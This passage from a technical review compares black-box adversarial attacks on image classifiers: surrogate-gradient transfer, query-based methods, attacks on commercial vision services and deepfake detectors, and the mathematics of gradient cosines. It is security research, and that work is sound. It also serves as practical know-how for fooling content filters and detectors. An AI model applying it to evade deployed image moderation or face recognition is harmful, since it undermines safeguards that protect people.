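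Adding surrogates helped a great deal, but the four surrogates did not fail independently. If each had failed a two-sided test 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would have failed together once in 10,000 tests, and a ten-step attack would have failed on about 0.1 percent of images. Without the fallback, the attack actually failed on 1.35 percent of images against VGG-16 and 19.8 percent against Inception-v3. The 10 percent figure comes from ResNet-152, which was not among the four, but that does not explain so large a gap. Gradients from different surrogates evidently tend to fail on the same images. Part of the cause is probably the victim's loss surface or the limit of the budget, and a better match between surrogate and victim would not remove that part.

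### Why the direction must fit the image

A sceptic could object that the two-sided test accounts for most of the attack's success and that any sensible list of directions would do as well. Ma and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the surrogate's gradient with a random vector. A single pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can also fool a network on many different images. If networks are vulnerable in roughly the same directions on every image, the attacker could compute those directions once and would not need a surrogate's gradient for each new image.

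Lord and colleagues tested this with SimBA, an attack by Guo and colleagues (2019) that goes through a fixed list of perpendicular directions, tries each in both signs, and keeps the steps that help. Because SimBA uses the same two-sided test as GFCS, the comparison isolates the value of the directions. They tried four lists:

- single pixels
- cosine waves
- the principal components of a set of photographs
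- the principal components of adversarial directions

For the last list, they collected gradients of random class scores over many images, put them in a matrix, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions that best reproduce the gradients.

The list made from gradients was clearly better than single pixels or the components of photographs, but only about as good as the cosine waves, which require no network. GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of the four. So most of what the surrogate contributes is specific to the image under attack and is lost when the attacker averages over many images. This is the best evidence in the paper that surrogate gradients contain information about the victim, and it does not depend on how often individual steps fail.

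### Whether the networks learn similar functions

GFCS shows that the surrogate's 1,000 or fewer directions include useful ones for the victim at most images. Lord and colleagues conclude more broadly that the networks are "in a fundamental sense learning similar functions", but the success of GFCS doesn't require that. To first order, a two-sided test succeeds whenever the direction is not exactly perpendicular to the victim's gradient, and the fallback allows further attempts until one works. Even the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured could be good enough.

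A stronger test would replace the victim's loss with the surrogate's loss over the whole budget. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. Shuyu Cheng, Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu, who worked on both this paper and the 2019 paper about tilted probes, still hold that the surrogate gradient "is localized and can be misleading". The paper's attack, P-BO, predicts the victim's loss at any image within the budget as λ times the surrogate's loss plus a correction. It fits the correction to the differences between the two losses at the images already queried, then queries the image with the highest sum of predicted loss and a bonus for uncertainty. λ sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate, from not at all at 0 to fully at 1.

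They proved a bound on how far the attack can fall short of the best possible image, and this bound is proportional to the distance between the victim's loss f and λf′, where f′ is the surrogate's loss. The distance is a norm in a space of functions, where one can also define an angle between two functions. If f and f′ both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, then

$$\lVert f-\lambda f' \rVert^2 = 1 - 2\lambda c + \lambda^2$$

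With full trust, this equals 2 − 2c, which is less than 1 only if c exceeds 0.5. When c is below 0.5, the bound is worse than with no surrogate. The best choice is λ = c, which never makes the bound worse.

The experiments on ImageNet used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an l-infinity budget and at most 1,000 queries per image. Untargeted success rates were as follows:

| Victim | No surrogate (λ = 0) | Full trust (λ = 1) | Adjusted λ |
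|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% |

Fully trusting the surrogate was clearly harmful. Adjusting its weight raised the success rate slightly and cut the average number of queries for successful attacks on Inception-v3 from 169 to 115. On CIFAR-10, however, full trust was nearly ideal. It cut the average against ResNet-50 from 83 queries to 16, and adjusting the weight saved only one more.

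The fitted weights follow the same pattern. By the fifth iteration, λ was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.4 on ImageNet. Taken as values of c in the simplified formula, these weights imply that full trust shortens the distance by 37 percent on CIFAR-10 but lengthens it by 10 percent on ImageNet. Even the best weight shortens it by only 8 percent on ImageNet. These figures are rough, because the attack estimates λ from a handful of queries, but they agree with the success rates. Cheng, Miao and colleagues also attribute the difference to lower similarity between ImageNet models. The claim that networks learn similar functions therefore looks sound for CIFAR-10 but too strong for ImageNet.

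A surrogate's loss can also be useful where its gradient is not. Cheng, Miao and colleagues attacked three image-captioning models, using a fourth, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. Against mPLUG-Owl, tilting random probes towards the surrogate's gradient lowered the success rate from 46.7 to 34.2 percent, while giving the surrogate's loss full weight raised the Bayesian attack's success rate from 79.2 to 83.3 percent. The test used only 120 images, and against the other two models the gradient helped as well.

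### Attacks with many surrogates

The strongest support for Lord and colleagues comes from attacks that combine many surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) presents BASES, an attack that runs PGD on a weighted sum of the losses of 20 ImageNet networks and submits the resulting image to the victim. If the victim still classifies the image correctly, BASES tries a higher and a lower weight for one surrogate, computes a new image for each, and keeps the one that comes closer to fooling the victim. It therefore uses its queries to the victim to search over 20 weights rather than over pixels.

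In untargeted attacks with an l-infinity budget of 16/255, BASES succeeded on 99.8 to 100 percent of 1,000 images against VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, using 1.2 queries on average. The first query, which used equal weights and no feedback from the victim, succeeded on more than 94 percent. Because it used no feedback, it was effectively an offline transfer attack. For these victims and this budget, transfer typically succeeds without any fallback.

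Cai and colleagues also reran GFCS using the code that Lord and colleagues released, with the same 20 surrogates and a limit of 500 queries. It succeeded on 99.7 to 100 percent of the images, with an average of 14 to 16 queries. This is useful confirmation because it comes from a competing group with no reason to make GFCS look good.

The 20 surrogates included close relatives of every victim, such as VGG-13 and a version of VGG-16 for VGG-19, and two other DenseNets for DenseNet-121. This similarity is a weaker objection to a second experiment. On TinyImageNet, Cai and colleagues attacked the same three network designs as Ma and colleagues, with the same l-infinity budget of 8/255. The 16 surrogates were VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets, but no ResNeXts. The attack succeeded on every image with an average of 1.0 queries, even against the two ResNeXt victims. Ma and colleagues had followed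 the gradient of a single ResNet-101 and succeeded on only 33 to 49 percent of images.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, warns that many comparisons of success rates between papers are invalid because the papers assume different attackers. Here the victims' designs and the budget match, and the main differences are the number of surrogates and the way the attacker computes the steps. The gap is so wide that most of the failures Ma and colleagues observed must come largely from relying on one surrogate and one sequence of steps, not from the victims alone.

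Cai and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, without knowing its networks or training data. With a budget of 12/255, they succeeded on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. But they counted any change in the service's top label as a success. The service uses a very broad set of labels, so a change from one correct description of a photograph to another would also count.

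Other attacks also use surrogates to narrow the search. Subspace Attack, one of several described in *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, looks for perturbations only in a small space that surrogate gradients define. Surrogates also help when the victim returns only its top label. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) reports about five times the success rate of competing attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries when a pretrained surrogate guides the search.

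### Newer architectures

Nearly all of these victim models are convolutional networks, which process an image through small filters that combine neighbouring pixels. Lord and colleagues tested only these, and left open whether some classes of networks learn responses so different that the attack fails. The obvious candidates are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other, and newer state-space models, which process the patches as a sequence.

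A convolutional surrogate still helps against a transformer, but less than against another convolutional network. In the experiments of Cheng, Miao and colleagues, tilting random probes towards the gradient of ResNet-152 raised the success rate by 18 percentage points against Inception-v3 and 20 points against MobileNet-v2, but by only 8.5 points against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The fitted weight λ was also lowest for ViT-B/16. Cai and colleagues found a similar difference in a targeted test that replayed stored images against six victims that returned only labels. Almost every image succeeded against five of the victims, but 37 percent failed against a large vision transformer.

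*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested a wider range of architectures and reran several older attacks with at most 100 queries per image. MCGAttack trains a generator of perturbations on surrogates and adapts it to the victim with queries, so it relies on a learned prior rather than raw surrogate gradients. AdvFlow is a useful comparison because it learns from clean images and needs no surrogate classifier.

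| Victim | Type | MCGAttack | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.6% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 49.4% | 5.8% |
| Swin | Transformer | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Vision Mamba | State-space | 32.1% | 8.1% |
| MambaVision | State-space | 20.9% | 3.4% |

At most part of the drop from ResNet-50 to the newer networks reflects a poor match with the surrogates, because AdvFlow declines at least as steeply in relative terms against all of them except Vision Mamba, where its decline is slightly smaller. The newer networks are evidently harder to fool within 100 queries by either method. Song and colleagues were also promoting an attack of their own and may have tuned the older ones less carefully. None of these experiments runs GFCS with and without its fallback against a transformer, which would most directly test the original claim.

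Offline attacks that use a transformer as the surrogate often transfer, even without any feedback. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), ordinary PGD on ViT-B/16 fooled that network on 99.9 percent of images and Swin-B, another transformer, on 45.6 percent. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports attacks from ViT-B on six convolutional networks. A standard attack with momentum succeeded on about 51 percent of images on average, and modifying the surrogate's forward pass before computing the gradient raised the average to 84.3 percent. The victims and the surrogate's learned weights were the same in both cases, so at least a third of the attempts had failed because of how the attacker computed the gradient, not because the two kinds of network had learned functions too different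 for transfer.

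## The case that success is what gets overestimated

GFCS can recover from a bad surrogate gradient because the attacker sees the victim's scores after every step. Researchers who think the success of transfer is overestimated mostly study attackers who get no such feedback. Without it, attacks often fail, and in several of the experiments most of them do. Most of these results are compatible with those of Lord and colleagues, but the two sides disagree about how well an offline attack works.

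### An attacker with one attempt

Katzir and Elovici object that papers on transfer typically report the share of altered images that fool the victim, usually between 30 and 70 percent by their account, while an attacker who has a single attempt needs to know whether one particular image will work. They give the example of a person who wants to cross an airport without being identified by its face recognition system. Even an 80 percent chance of success would be unacceptable, because it leaves a 20 percent chance of detection. They argue similarly about state espionage, where a failed attack can expose the attacker's identity and methods.

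An average success rate also doesn't show how success is distributed. An average of 36 percent could mean that each altered image fools 36 of 100 possible victims, or that 36 percent of the images fool every victim and the rest fool none. An attacker who can tell the good images from the bad ones can avoid failure in the second case, but in the first, any image may fail.

Whether an altered image transfers depends on the victim's decision boundaries, which depend on the training data, the training algorithm and the random initial weights. An attacker might learn the first two but will not know the initial weights. Katzir and Elovici therefore tested whether different initial weights alone make transfer unpredictable. They trained one surrogate and 100 victims on MNIST, all with the same architecture and data, and made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images. On average, a version fooled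 8 percent of the victims. In a similar test with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the average was 36 percent.

They then trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 and used two as surrogates and 100 as victims. For each of 100 images, they ran the same 100 attacks on both surrogates, which gave them matched pairs of altered images. They defined "surrogate agreement" as the share of tests in which both images in a pair succeeded against a victim or both failed. If both fail in seven of ten tests, both succeed in one, and the results differ in two, the agreement is 0.8. Without the seven double failures, it is about 0.33.

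Overall agreement was 0.80 for untargeted transfer and 0.82 for targeted transfer. When Katzir and Elovici removed the altered images that fooled no victim, agreement fell to 0.27 and 0.14. They conclude that even an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training data cannot predict transfer from their own laboratory tests.

The two untargeted figures also imply that success with one surrogate is a useful sign of success with the other, but far from a guarantee. The results differed in 20 percent of all tests, which was 73 percent of the tests that remained after the removal. The remaining tests were about 27 percent of the total, so both surrogates succeeded in at most 7 percent. At that maximum, each surrogate succeeded in about 17 percent of tests on average, and when one succeeded, the other also did a little over 40 percent of the time.

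### How predictable the images were

Surrogate agreement shows what happens when the attacker replaces the surrogate and computes a new image. An attacker with one attempt could instead keep a finished image and test it on many practice victims. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this would work well if the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training data. Across all the altered images, the untargeted success rates averaged 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With that average, the standard deviation could be at most 0.48, and only if every rate were exactly 0 or 1. Most images must therefore have fooled either nearly all of the 100 victims or nearly none. Katzir and Elovici report that perfect transfer was extremely rare, so many of the successful images presumably fell just short of it.

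On MNIST, success depended mainly on the original image. Success rates for different alterations of the same image had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 across all images. Unlike the person at the airport, an attacker who can choose the image can look for an easy one, although very few images had an average success rate of 0.8 or higher.

The choice of attack also made failure more likely. Katzir and Elovici used a version of HopSkipJump, which moves along the surrogate's decision boundary and returns an image very close to it. Suppose the surrogate's boundary lies at a distance of 3 from the original image and the victim's at 3.2 in the same direction. An altered image at 3.01 fools only the surrogate, but one at 5 fools both networks if neither has another boundary in between. An attacker with only one attempt would have good reason to go well past the surrogate's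 boundary.

Their argument is stronger when the attacker does not know what kind of classifier they are attacking. They tested the altered MNIST images on 100 random forests, which classify by combining the votes of many decision trees. The average image fooled 74 percent of the forests but only 8 percent of the neural networks, and the correlation between an image's two rates was only 0.24. An attacker who practised on neural networks would have learned little about which images fool a forest and would have greatly underestimated how often they do, so the error is not always an overestimate.

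Using more surrogates makes an attack more likely to succeed, but not certain to. Someone who rejects an 80 percent chance of avoiding detection may also reject the 94 percent or more that Cai and colleagues achieved at the first attempt with 20 surrogates. GFCS is no use at the airport either, because every query that leaves the classification correct is a failed attempt. Transfer can therefore succeed on most images and still be unsuitable for this attacker.

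### From convolutional networks to other types

Most success rates for transfer come from tests between convolutional networks. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, argue that this makes transfer look easier than it is. They retested 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet networks of four types, using 5,000 images and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. Besides convolutional networks and transformers, they included two less familiar types:

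- Spiking networks pass on discrete pulses when a neuron's accumulated input reaches a threshold. The ones in this test were converted from convolutional networks.
- Dynamic networks first examine a reduced copy of the image and then, if they are still unsure, smaller regions at full resolution.

The next table gives the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each range covers the victims of one type, and the last column gives the result of the most successful of nine attacks on each victim.

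| Type of victim | Number of victims | Plain PGD | Best attack for each victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 3 | 12–49% | 56–93% |
| Transformer | 7 | 1–8% | 5–30% |
| Dynamic | 3 | 7–10% | 24–36% |
| Spiking | 4 | 35–54% | 79–88% |

Every attack succeeds much less often on transformers than on convolutional networks. The last column somewhat overstates an offline attacker's success, since such an attacker does not know which attack will work best. LinBP, which skips nonlinear layers when it computes the gradient, was the best attack on all three convolutional victims. On transformers, it did worse than SGM, which gives more weight to the gradient that passes through a network's skip connections.

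Even among convolutional networks, the results give mixed support to Lord and colleagues' claim that transfer typically succeeds, because offline success depended on the attack. Plain PGD failed on more than half of the images against all three networks, while LinBP succeeded on 92 percent against VGG-16 and 93 percent against DenseNet-121.

The difference between convolutional networks and transformers also doesn't extend to every network type. Spiking networks were about as easy to fool as convolutional ones, or easier, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the spiking networks' poor robustness. Some of these successes may be ordinary errors, because only the seven surrogates had to classify the unaltered images correctly.

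Transfer also depends on which model is the surrogate. Plain PGD transferred from ResNet-50 to the transformer ViT-B/16 on 2 percent of images, but from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 on 10 percent. With an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, the rates rose to 7 and 37 percent. A convolutional surrogate is therefore a poor choice against an unknown victim, but this does not make surrogates in general useless.

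Yu and colleagues also proposed three stricter measures:

- the share of altered images that fool the average prediction of all 18 networks
- the average number of networks that an image fools
- the share of images that fool all 18

With PGD on ResNet-50, the results were 2.7 percent, 4.2 networks and 0.1 percent. The count of networks fooled normally includes the surrogate itself. The random resizing attack on ViT-B/16 did much better, with 36.6 percent, 9.4 networks and 5.6 percent. According to the paper's abstract, no single image transfers to all the networks, but 5.6 percent of the 5,000 images, or about 280, did.

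An attacker usually needs to fool one system, so a low success rate against all 18 networks at once is weak evidence of the risk to any one of them. The average number of networks fooled is more relevant when the attacker does not know which type the victim is. Even the best attacks fooled only about half of the networks on average.

### Commercial image services

Commercial services are a harder test because the attacker knows neither the network nor its training data. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) attacked the services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. It combined surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings, and altered the same 200 images in each. For object classification, the images came from ten ImageNet classes.

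These services return several labels for an image, often broader or narrower than the ImageNet class. Mao and colleagues therefore listed acceptable labels for each class and counted an attack as successful only if none of those labels remained above a confidence threshold. With ResNet surrogates, the average success rates were 23.2 percent against Google, 19.3 percent against Baidu, 7.1 percent against AWS and 6.4 percent against Aliyun. Cai and colleagues had achieved a much higher success rate against Google's service, but they used many surrogates and several queries, and they defined success more loosely.

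Mao and colleagues point out that the averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random. The averages include three attacks designed to find very small perturbations, which an attacker interested in transfer would avoid. FGSM, the simple one-step attack, succeeded about 7 percentage points more often than PGD and about 12 points more often than those three. Mao and colleagues consider the threat serious because even an inexperienced attacker can expect some success at very low cost. Someone who uploads 100 forbidden images to a service and gets 20 past its filter may be satisfied with a rate that the person at the airport would find useless.

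Mao and colleagues found little evidence that making the surrogate more like the victim improves transfer. The choice of service accounted for 64.5 percent of the variation in success rates, and the attack algorithm for another 24 percent. The surrogate's pretraining and training data together added about 1 percent, and the number of layers added almost nothing. Mao and colleagues expected pretraining on all of ImageNet to make the surrogates more similar to the services. It made the surrogates more accurate but lowered untargeted success by about 2 percentage points, although it slightly increased how often a service returned the same wrong class as the surrogate. In a separate test on gender classification, pretraining helped the attack.

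Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is not a well-defined concept. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the features they varied, which seemed likely to increase similarity, predicted little. They could not inspect the services to measure how similar the networks were.

Another of their tests raises doubts about how much of the success comes from gradients at all. They changed every input value at random by either +0.1 or −0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images succeeded at higher rates than the average gradient attack against every service:

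| Service | Average over attacks with ResNet surrogates | Random patterns selected with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 25.4% |

A change of 0.1 is about 25 on a scale of 255, so the random patterns were large. Liu and colleagues found that Gaussian noise of nearly this size made ImageNet networks misclassify 14 to 33 percent of images without any surrogate. Distortion alone may explain much of the success in the last column. But the surrogate still selected the patterns, and its contribution is unclear.

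The surrogate's probabilities also partly predicted which images would transfer. The chance of success rose almost linearly with the gap between the surrogate's probability for the wrong class and its next highest probability. The gap between the raw scores predicted success much less reliably. An offline attacker can therefore use the probabilities to choose images that are more likely to transfer, contrary to the strongest version of Katzir and Elovici's claim, but can't be certain that any one of them will.

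### A smaller budget and stricter counting

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) proposed rules meant to separate real transfer from damage to the image. It reduced the usual l-infinity budget from 16/255 to 4/255 and used 500 images that every system in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. It also tested targeted attacks, and transfer between ordinary and robustly trained networks of the same architecture. A shared architecture was not enough for attacks to transfer reliably. With PGD at 4/255, attacks made on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded against a robustly trained one 0.4 percent of the time, and attacks in the other direction succeeded 5.6 percent of the time.

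Attacks on ordinary networks also succeeded much less often with the smaller budget. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best of seven attacks was OPS, which transforms the image while computing the perturbation. At 16/255, it fooled ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on an average of 71.9 percent of images. At 4/255, the average fell to 14.3 percent, although OPS still fooled the surrogate itself on 96.4 percent. The other attacks averaged less than 9 percent at 4/255.

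Wang, Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that the usual tests overestimate genuine transfer, because a large perturbation can damage the image without exploiting a weakness the networks share. But plain PGD, with the same surrogate and the same limit of 16/255, succeeded only 6.2 percent of the time. A perturbation within that limit is therefore not enough by itself to fool these victim models, and how OPS chooses the perturbation must matter a great deal.

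Even if the surrogate and the victim shared a useful direction, a smaller budget would reduce success, because the attack could run out of budget before the victim's margin loss passed zero. The results at 4/255 therefore show how dangerous transfer is when the change to the image must be very small, not that the successes at 16/255 were spurious.

The choice of surrogate makes a large difference here as well. At 16/255, OPS averaged 95.5 percent against the other three ordinary networks when the surrogate was ConvNeXt-B instead of ResNet-50. Wang, Zheng and colleagues see this as another sign that the larger budget is too permissive, but ConvNeXt-B may simply be a better surrogate. Running OPS from ConvNeXt-B at 4/255 would help decide between these explanations.

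### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira give better evidence about similarity in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (September 2026), because they trained both the surrogates and the victims. They trained 60 networks to distinguish manipulated images of faces from authentic ones, using every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Each network served as a surrogate for all the others. The attacks altered 2,000 manipulated images, within an l-infinity budget of 8/255, to make detectors classify them as authentic.

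They used a version of AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and CW-EOT, which optimises the margin over many slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the image. Both attacks fooled the surrogate itself on more than 99 percent of images on average, but AutoAttack fooled another detector on only 7.2 percent and CW-EOT on only 19.5 percent.

These averages conceal large differences between pairs of detectors. To isolate the effect of each shared feature, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs that matched in the other relevant features. The table gives the average increase in success rate, in percentage points, when the surrogate and the victim shared a feature:

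| Shared feature | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Similarity between surrogate and victim clearly mattered here, unlike in the tests on commercial services, probably because Mamede and colleagues knew which features each pair shared, whereas Mao and colleagues had to guess. An attacker has an advantage when starting from the same public pretrained network as the defender, but pretraining a surrogate on ImageNet does not help in the same way if the victim started from something else. Mamede and colleagues trained only one detector for each combination, so they could not measure how much the results depend on the initial weights, whose effect Katzir and Elovici had isolated.

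Mamede and colleagues also report low average success rates, but they argue that averaging over surrogates makes victims look safer than they are, because an attacker may have a better surrogate than average. To estimate an upper limit, they counted an image as a success if any altered version of it fooled the victim. They excluded surrogates that had the victim's network design or had seen all of its manipulated training images, but still allowed shared pretraining. The average success rate by this measure was 64.5 percent.

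This figure does not apply to an attacker with one attempt. Depending on the victim, 30 or 40 surrogates were eligible, and each supplied two altered versions of every image, so the attacker would have had 60 or 80 versions to choose from and no sure way to pick one that worked without seeing the victim's outputs. An attacker who could submit them one after another would find a working version whenever one existed. If the versions failed independently and each succeeded only 5 percent of the time, at least one of 60 would work on 95 percent of images. The actual figure of 64.5 percent suggests that failures cluster on certain images and victims, so each additional surrogate of the same kind would probably help less.

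## How closely the two gradients must agree

Researchers who distrust surrogate gradients and researchers who rely on them can cite the same small cosines. Liu and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of ImageNet networks and called the gradients almost orthogonal. But two unrelated directions in 150,000 dimensions are typically much closer to perpendicular than that. How much agreement an attack needs depends on the number of dimensions, the budget, the step size and the feedback from the victim. At commonly used budgets, the measured cosines are close to the amount needed, which may explain much of the disagreement among researchers.

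### The cosine of a random direction

Take a random direction of length 1 in D dimensions. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is larger than another on average, so the mean square of each is 1/D. The axes are arbitrary, so let the first one point along the victim's gradient. The first coordinate is then the cosine between the random direction and that gradient, and therefore

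$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2] = \frac{1}{D}$$

The cosine between two random directions in D dimensions can have either sign, and its typical size is about 1/√D. For the CIFAR data sets, D is 32 × 32 × 3, or 3,072, which gives a typical size of 0.018. For an ImageNet network that takes 224 × 224 images, D is 150,528 and the typical size is 0.0026. For Inception-v3, it is 0.0019.

The cosines that Liu and colleagues measured are thus 4 to 16 times what chance would give. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues measured much larger cosines, from 0.108 to 0.235, between a victim and eight surrogates, but these are only 6 to 13 times the chance level, so the two sets of surrogates look about equally good relative to chance. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues measured cosines on unaltered photographs, while Ma and colleagues averaged them over the steps of an attack.

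### What a cosine is worth in queries

An attacker who can read the victim's scores could estimate its gradient from random probes instead of using a surrogate. A theorem by Cheng and colleagues lets us calculate how many queries that estimate would need to match the surrogate gradient's cosine with the victim's gradient.

They judge an estimate by its expected squared distance from the victim's gradient g, after scaling the estimate to make this distance as small as possible. For a surrogate gradient with cosine α, the result is (1 − α²)‖g‖². For an average over q random probes, the theorem gives

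$$L = \lVert g\rVert^2 - \frac{(g^\top C g)^2}{\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right) g^\top C^2 g + \frac{1}{q}\, g^\top C g}$$

where C is the average of uuᵀ over the probe directions u. If the attacker favours no direction, C is the identity matrix divided by D. Then gᵀCg is ‖g‖²/D and gᵀC²g is ‖g‖²/D², and the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{L}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = 1 - \frac{q}{D+q-1}$$

So q random probes are as good as a surrogate whose squared cosine is q/(D + q − 1). Solving for q gives the number of probes that a surrogate replaces at each step, α²(D − 1)/(1 − α²):

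| Cosine | CIFAR (D = 3,072) | ImageNet, 224 pixels (D = 150,528) | Inception-v3 (D = 268,203) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 15 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | 60 | 107 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 241 | 430 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 1,520 | 2,709 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 6,272 | 11,175 |

A surrogate gradient whose cosine with the victim's gradient is 0.04 is nearly useless on CIFAR, where five probes do as well. On ImageNet it saves the attacker 241 probes at every step, and computing it takes no queries. A surrogate gradient can therefore be almost orthogonal to the victim's and still be very useful, because the attacker does not have the victim's gradient and would otherwise have to estimate it with probes.

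Cheng and colleagues also worked out when an attacker should skip the probes altogether. Their method tilts each probe towards the surrogate's gradient, and the best tilt is complete, so that only the surrogate's gradient remains, when

$$\alpha^2 \ge \frac{2q-1}{D+2q-2}$$

With the usual q = 50 probes, using the surrogate alone is best only if the cosine α between the two gradients is at least 0.177 on CIFAR, 0.026 on ImageNet at 224 pixels and 0.019 for Inception-v3. If α² is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2), where D is the number of input dimensions, it is best to ignore the surrogate. This lower limit is roughly the chance level. Between the two limits, a mixture of surrogate and random probes is best. The upper limit for α² is about twice the value at which the surrogate alone matches 50 random probes, because an attacker who has both can combine them.

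The rule is based only on the quality of the estimate, not on the number of queries needed to make it. So an attacker with few queries should rely on the surrogate at somewhat lower cosines than the rule suggests.

An attacker can apply this rule without knowing the victim's gradient, g. One probe along the surrogate's gradient gives its inner product with g. Ten random probes give an estimate of the length of g, with a statistical error of about 22 percent, because the squared inner product of g with a random probe averages ‖g‖²/D. Cheng and colleagues save queries by re-estimating the length only every ten steps.

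The reported query counts suggest that the surrogate, ResNet-152, often fell short of the 0.026 threshold. Under the l2 norm, random probes alone needed an average of 673 queries against ResNet-50, or about 13 steps at 51 queries each. A surrogate that stayed above the threshold would have given a better direction at each step for about three queries, or roughly 40 in total. The actual average with an adjusted tilt was 265. That average includes some hard images that need many queries, but the surrogate's gradient alone was evidently not good enough at a large share of the steps.

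### Cheaper probes

The table overstates the value of a surrogate if the attacker can choose better probes. Smooth patterns capture a disproportionate share of an image classifier's gradient. Cheng and colleagues therefore also drew probes as random images of 50 by 50 pixels and enlarged them to full size. These probes lie in a space of only 7,500 dimensions.

If this smaller space has d dimensions and contains a share A² of the squared length of the victim's gradient, then by the same theorem q probes have an effective squared cosine of A²q/(d + q − 1). For 50 probes on a 224-pixel image, smooth probes beat unrestricted ones when A² exceeds 5 percent. If A² is 20 percent, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 replaces about 395 smooth probes instead of 1,520 unrestricted ones, and the threshold for relying on the surrogate alone rises from a cosine of 0.026 to 0.051, which is above every average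 that Liu and colleagues measured.

In the experiments, smooth probes without a surrogate cut the average number of queries by 30 percent for Inception-v3, 50 percent for VGG-16 and 36 percent for ResNet-50. Adding the surrogate to unrestricted probes cut queries by 43, 56 and 61 percent, while adding it to smooth probes cut them by only 29, 33 and 46 percent. The surrogate still clearly helped, but part of its contribution is a preference for smooth patterns, which an attacker can get without one.

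### How much agreement fits within the budget

None of this helps an offline attacker, who has no queries to save. That attacker needs the victim's loss to rise far enough before the budget runs out. The results with random probes give a rough estimate of the cosine this requires.

Against ResNet-50, the attack of Cheng and colleagues with unrestricted random probes succeeded on 99.6 percent of images. By the formula above, the cosine between each step and the victim's gradient was only about 0.018. The average successful attack took about 13 steps of length 2, so to first order it raised the loss about as much as moving 13 × 2 × 0.018, or about 0.48, along the victim's gradient. An attack can therefore succeed while moving the image only slightly in the right direction. Most of each random step is wasted, but the wasted parts point in different directions and partly cancel, so the attack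 can take many steps without exceeding its budget.

A surrogate's errors do not cancel in this way if its gradient keeps pointing in about the same direction. The attacker then moves in a nearly straight line for at most the budget, which is 12.3 here. To gain as much as the random probes did, the cosine between the two gradients must be at least 0.48/12.3, or about 0.04. The same calculation gives 0.044 for VGG-16 and 0.043 for Inception-v3.

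The estimate assumes that the gradient's length changes similarly along both paths, and it describes an average image, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It does fit the two experiments of Liu and colleagues, however, whose perturbations were much smaller and much larger than this budget:

| Perturbation | l2 length at 224 pixels | Cosine needed | Images that fooled other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
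| Small (root-mean-square change of about 1.4) | 2.1 | about 0.2 | 0–16% |
| Large (root-mean-square change of about 23) | 35 | about 0.014 | 61–95% |

Their measured cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 are far below the first requirement and mostly above the second. At the intermediate budget that Cheng and colleagues and Lord and colleagues use, transfer requires a cosine of about 0.04, which is at the top of the measured range. Modest differences in the surrogate, the image or the attack can therefore decide whether transfer succeeds, and researchers who choose them differently can honestly report opposite results.

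### Step length and curvature

So far, the calculations treat the loss as linear. Let v be a direction of length 1 whose cosine with the victim's gradient is c, and let η be the step length. To second order, the loss f after a step along v or in the opposite direction is

$$f(x \pm \eta v) \approx f(x) \pm \eta\, c\,\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of the loss along v. The linear term changes sign with the direction, but the curvature term does not. If κ is zero or positive and c is not zero, at least one of the two directions raises the loss. Both can fail only if κ is negative and

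$$|c| < \frac{\eta\,|\kappa|}{2\lVert g\rVert}$$

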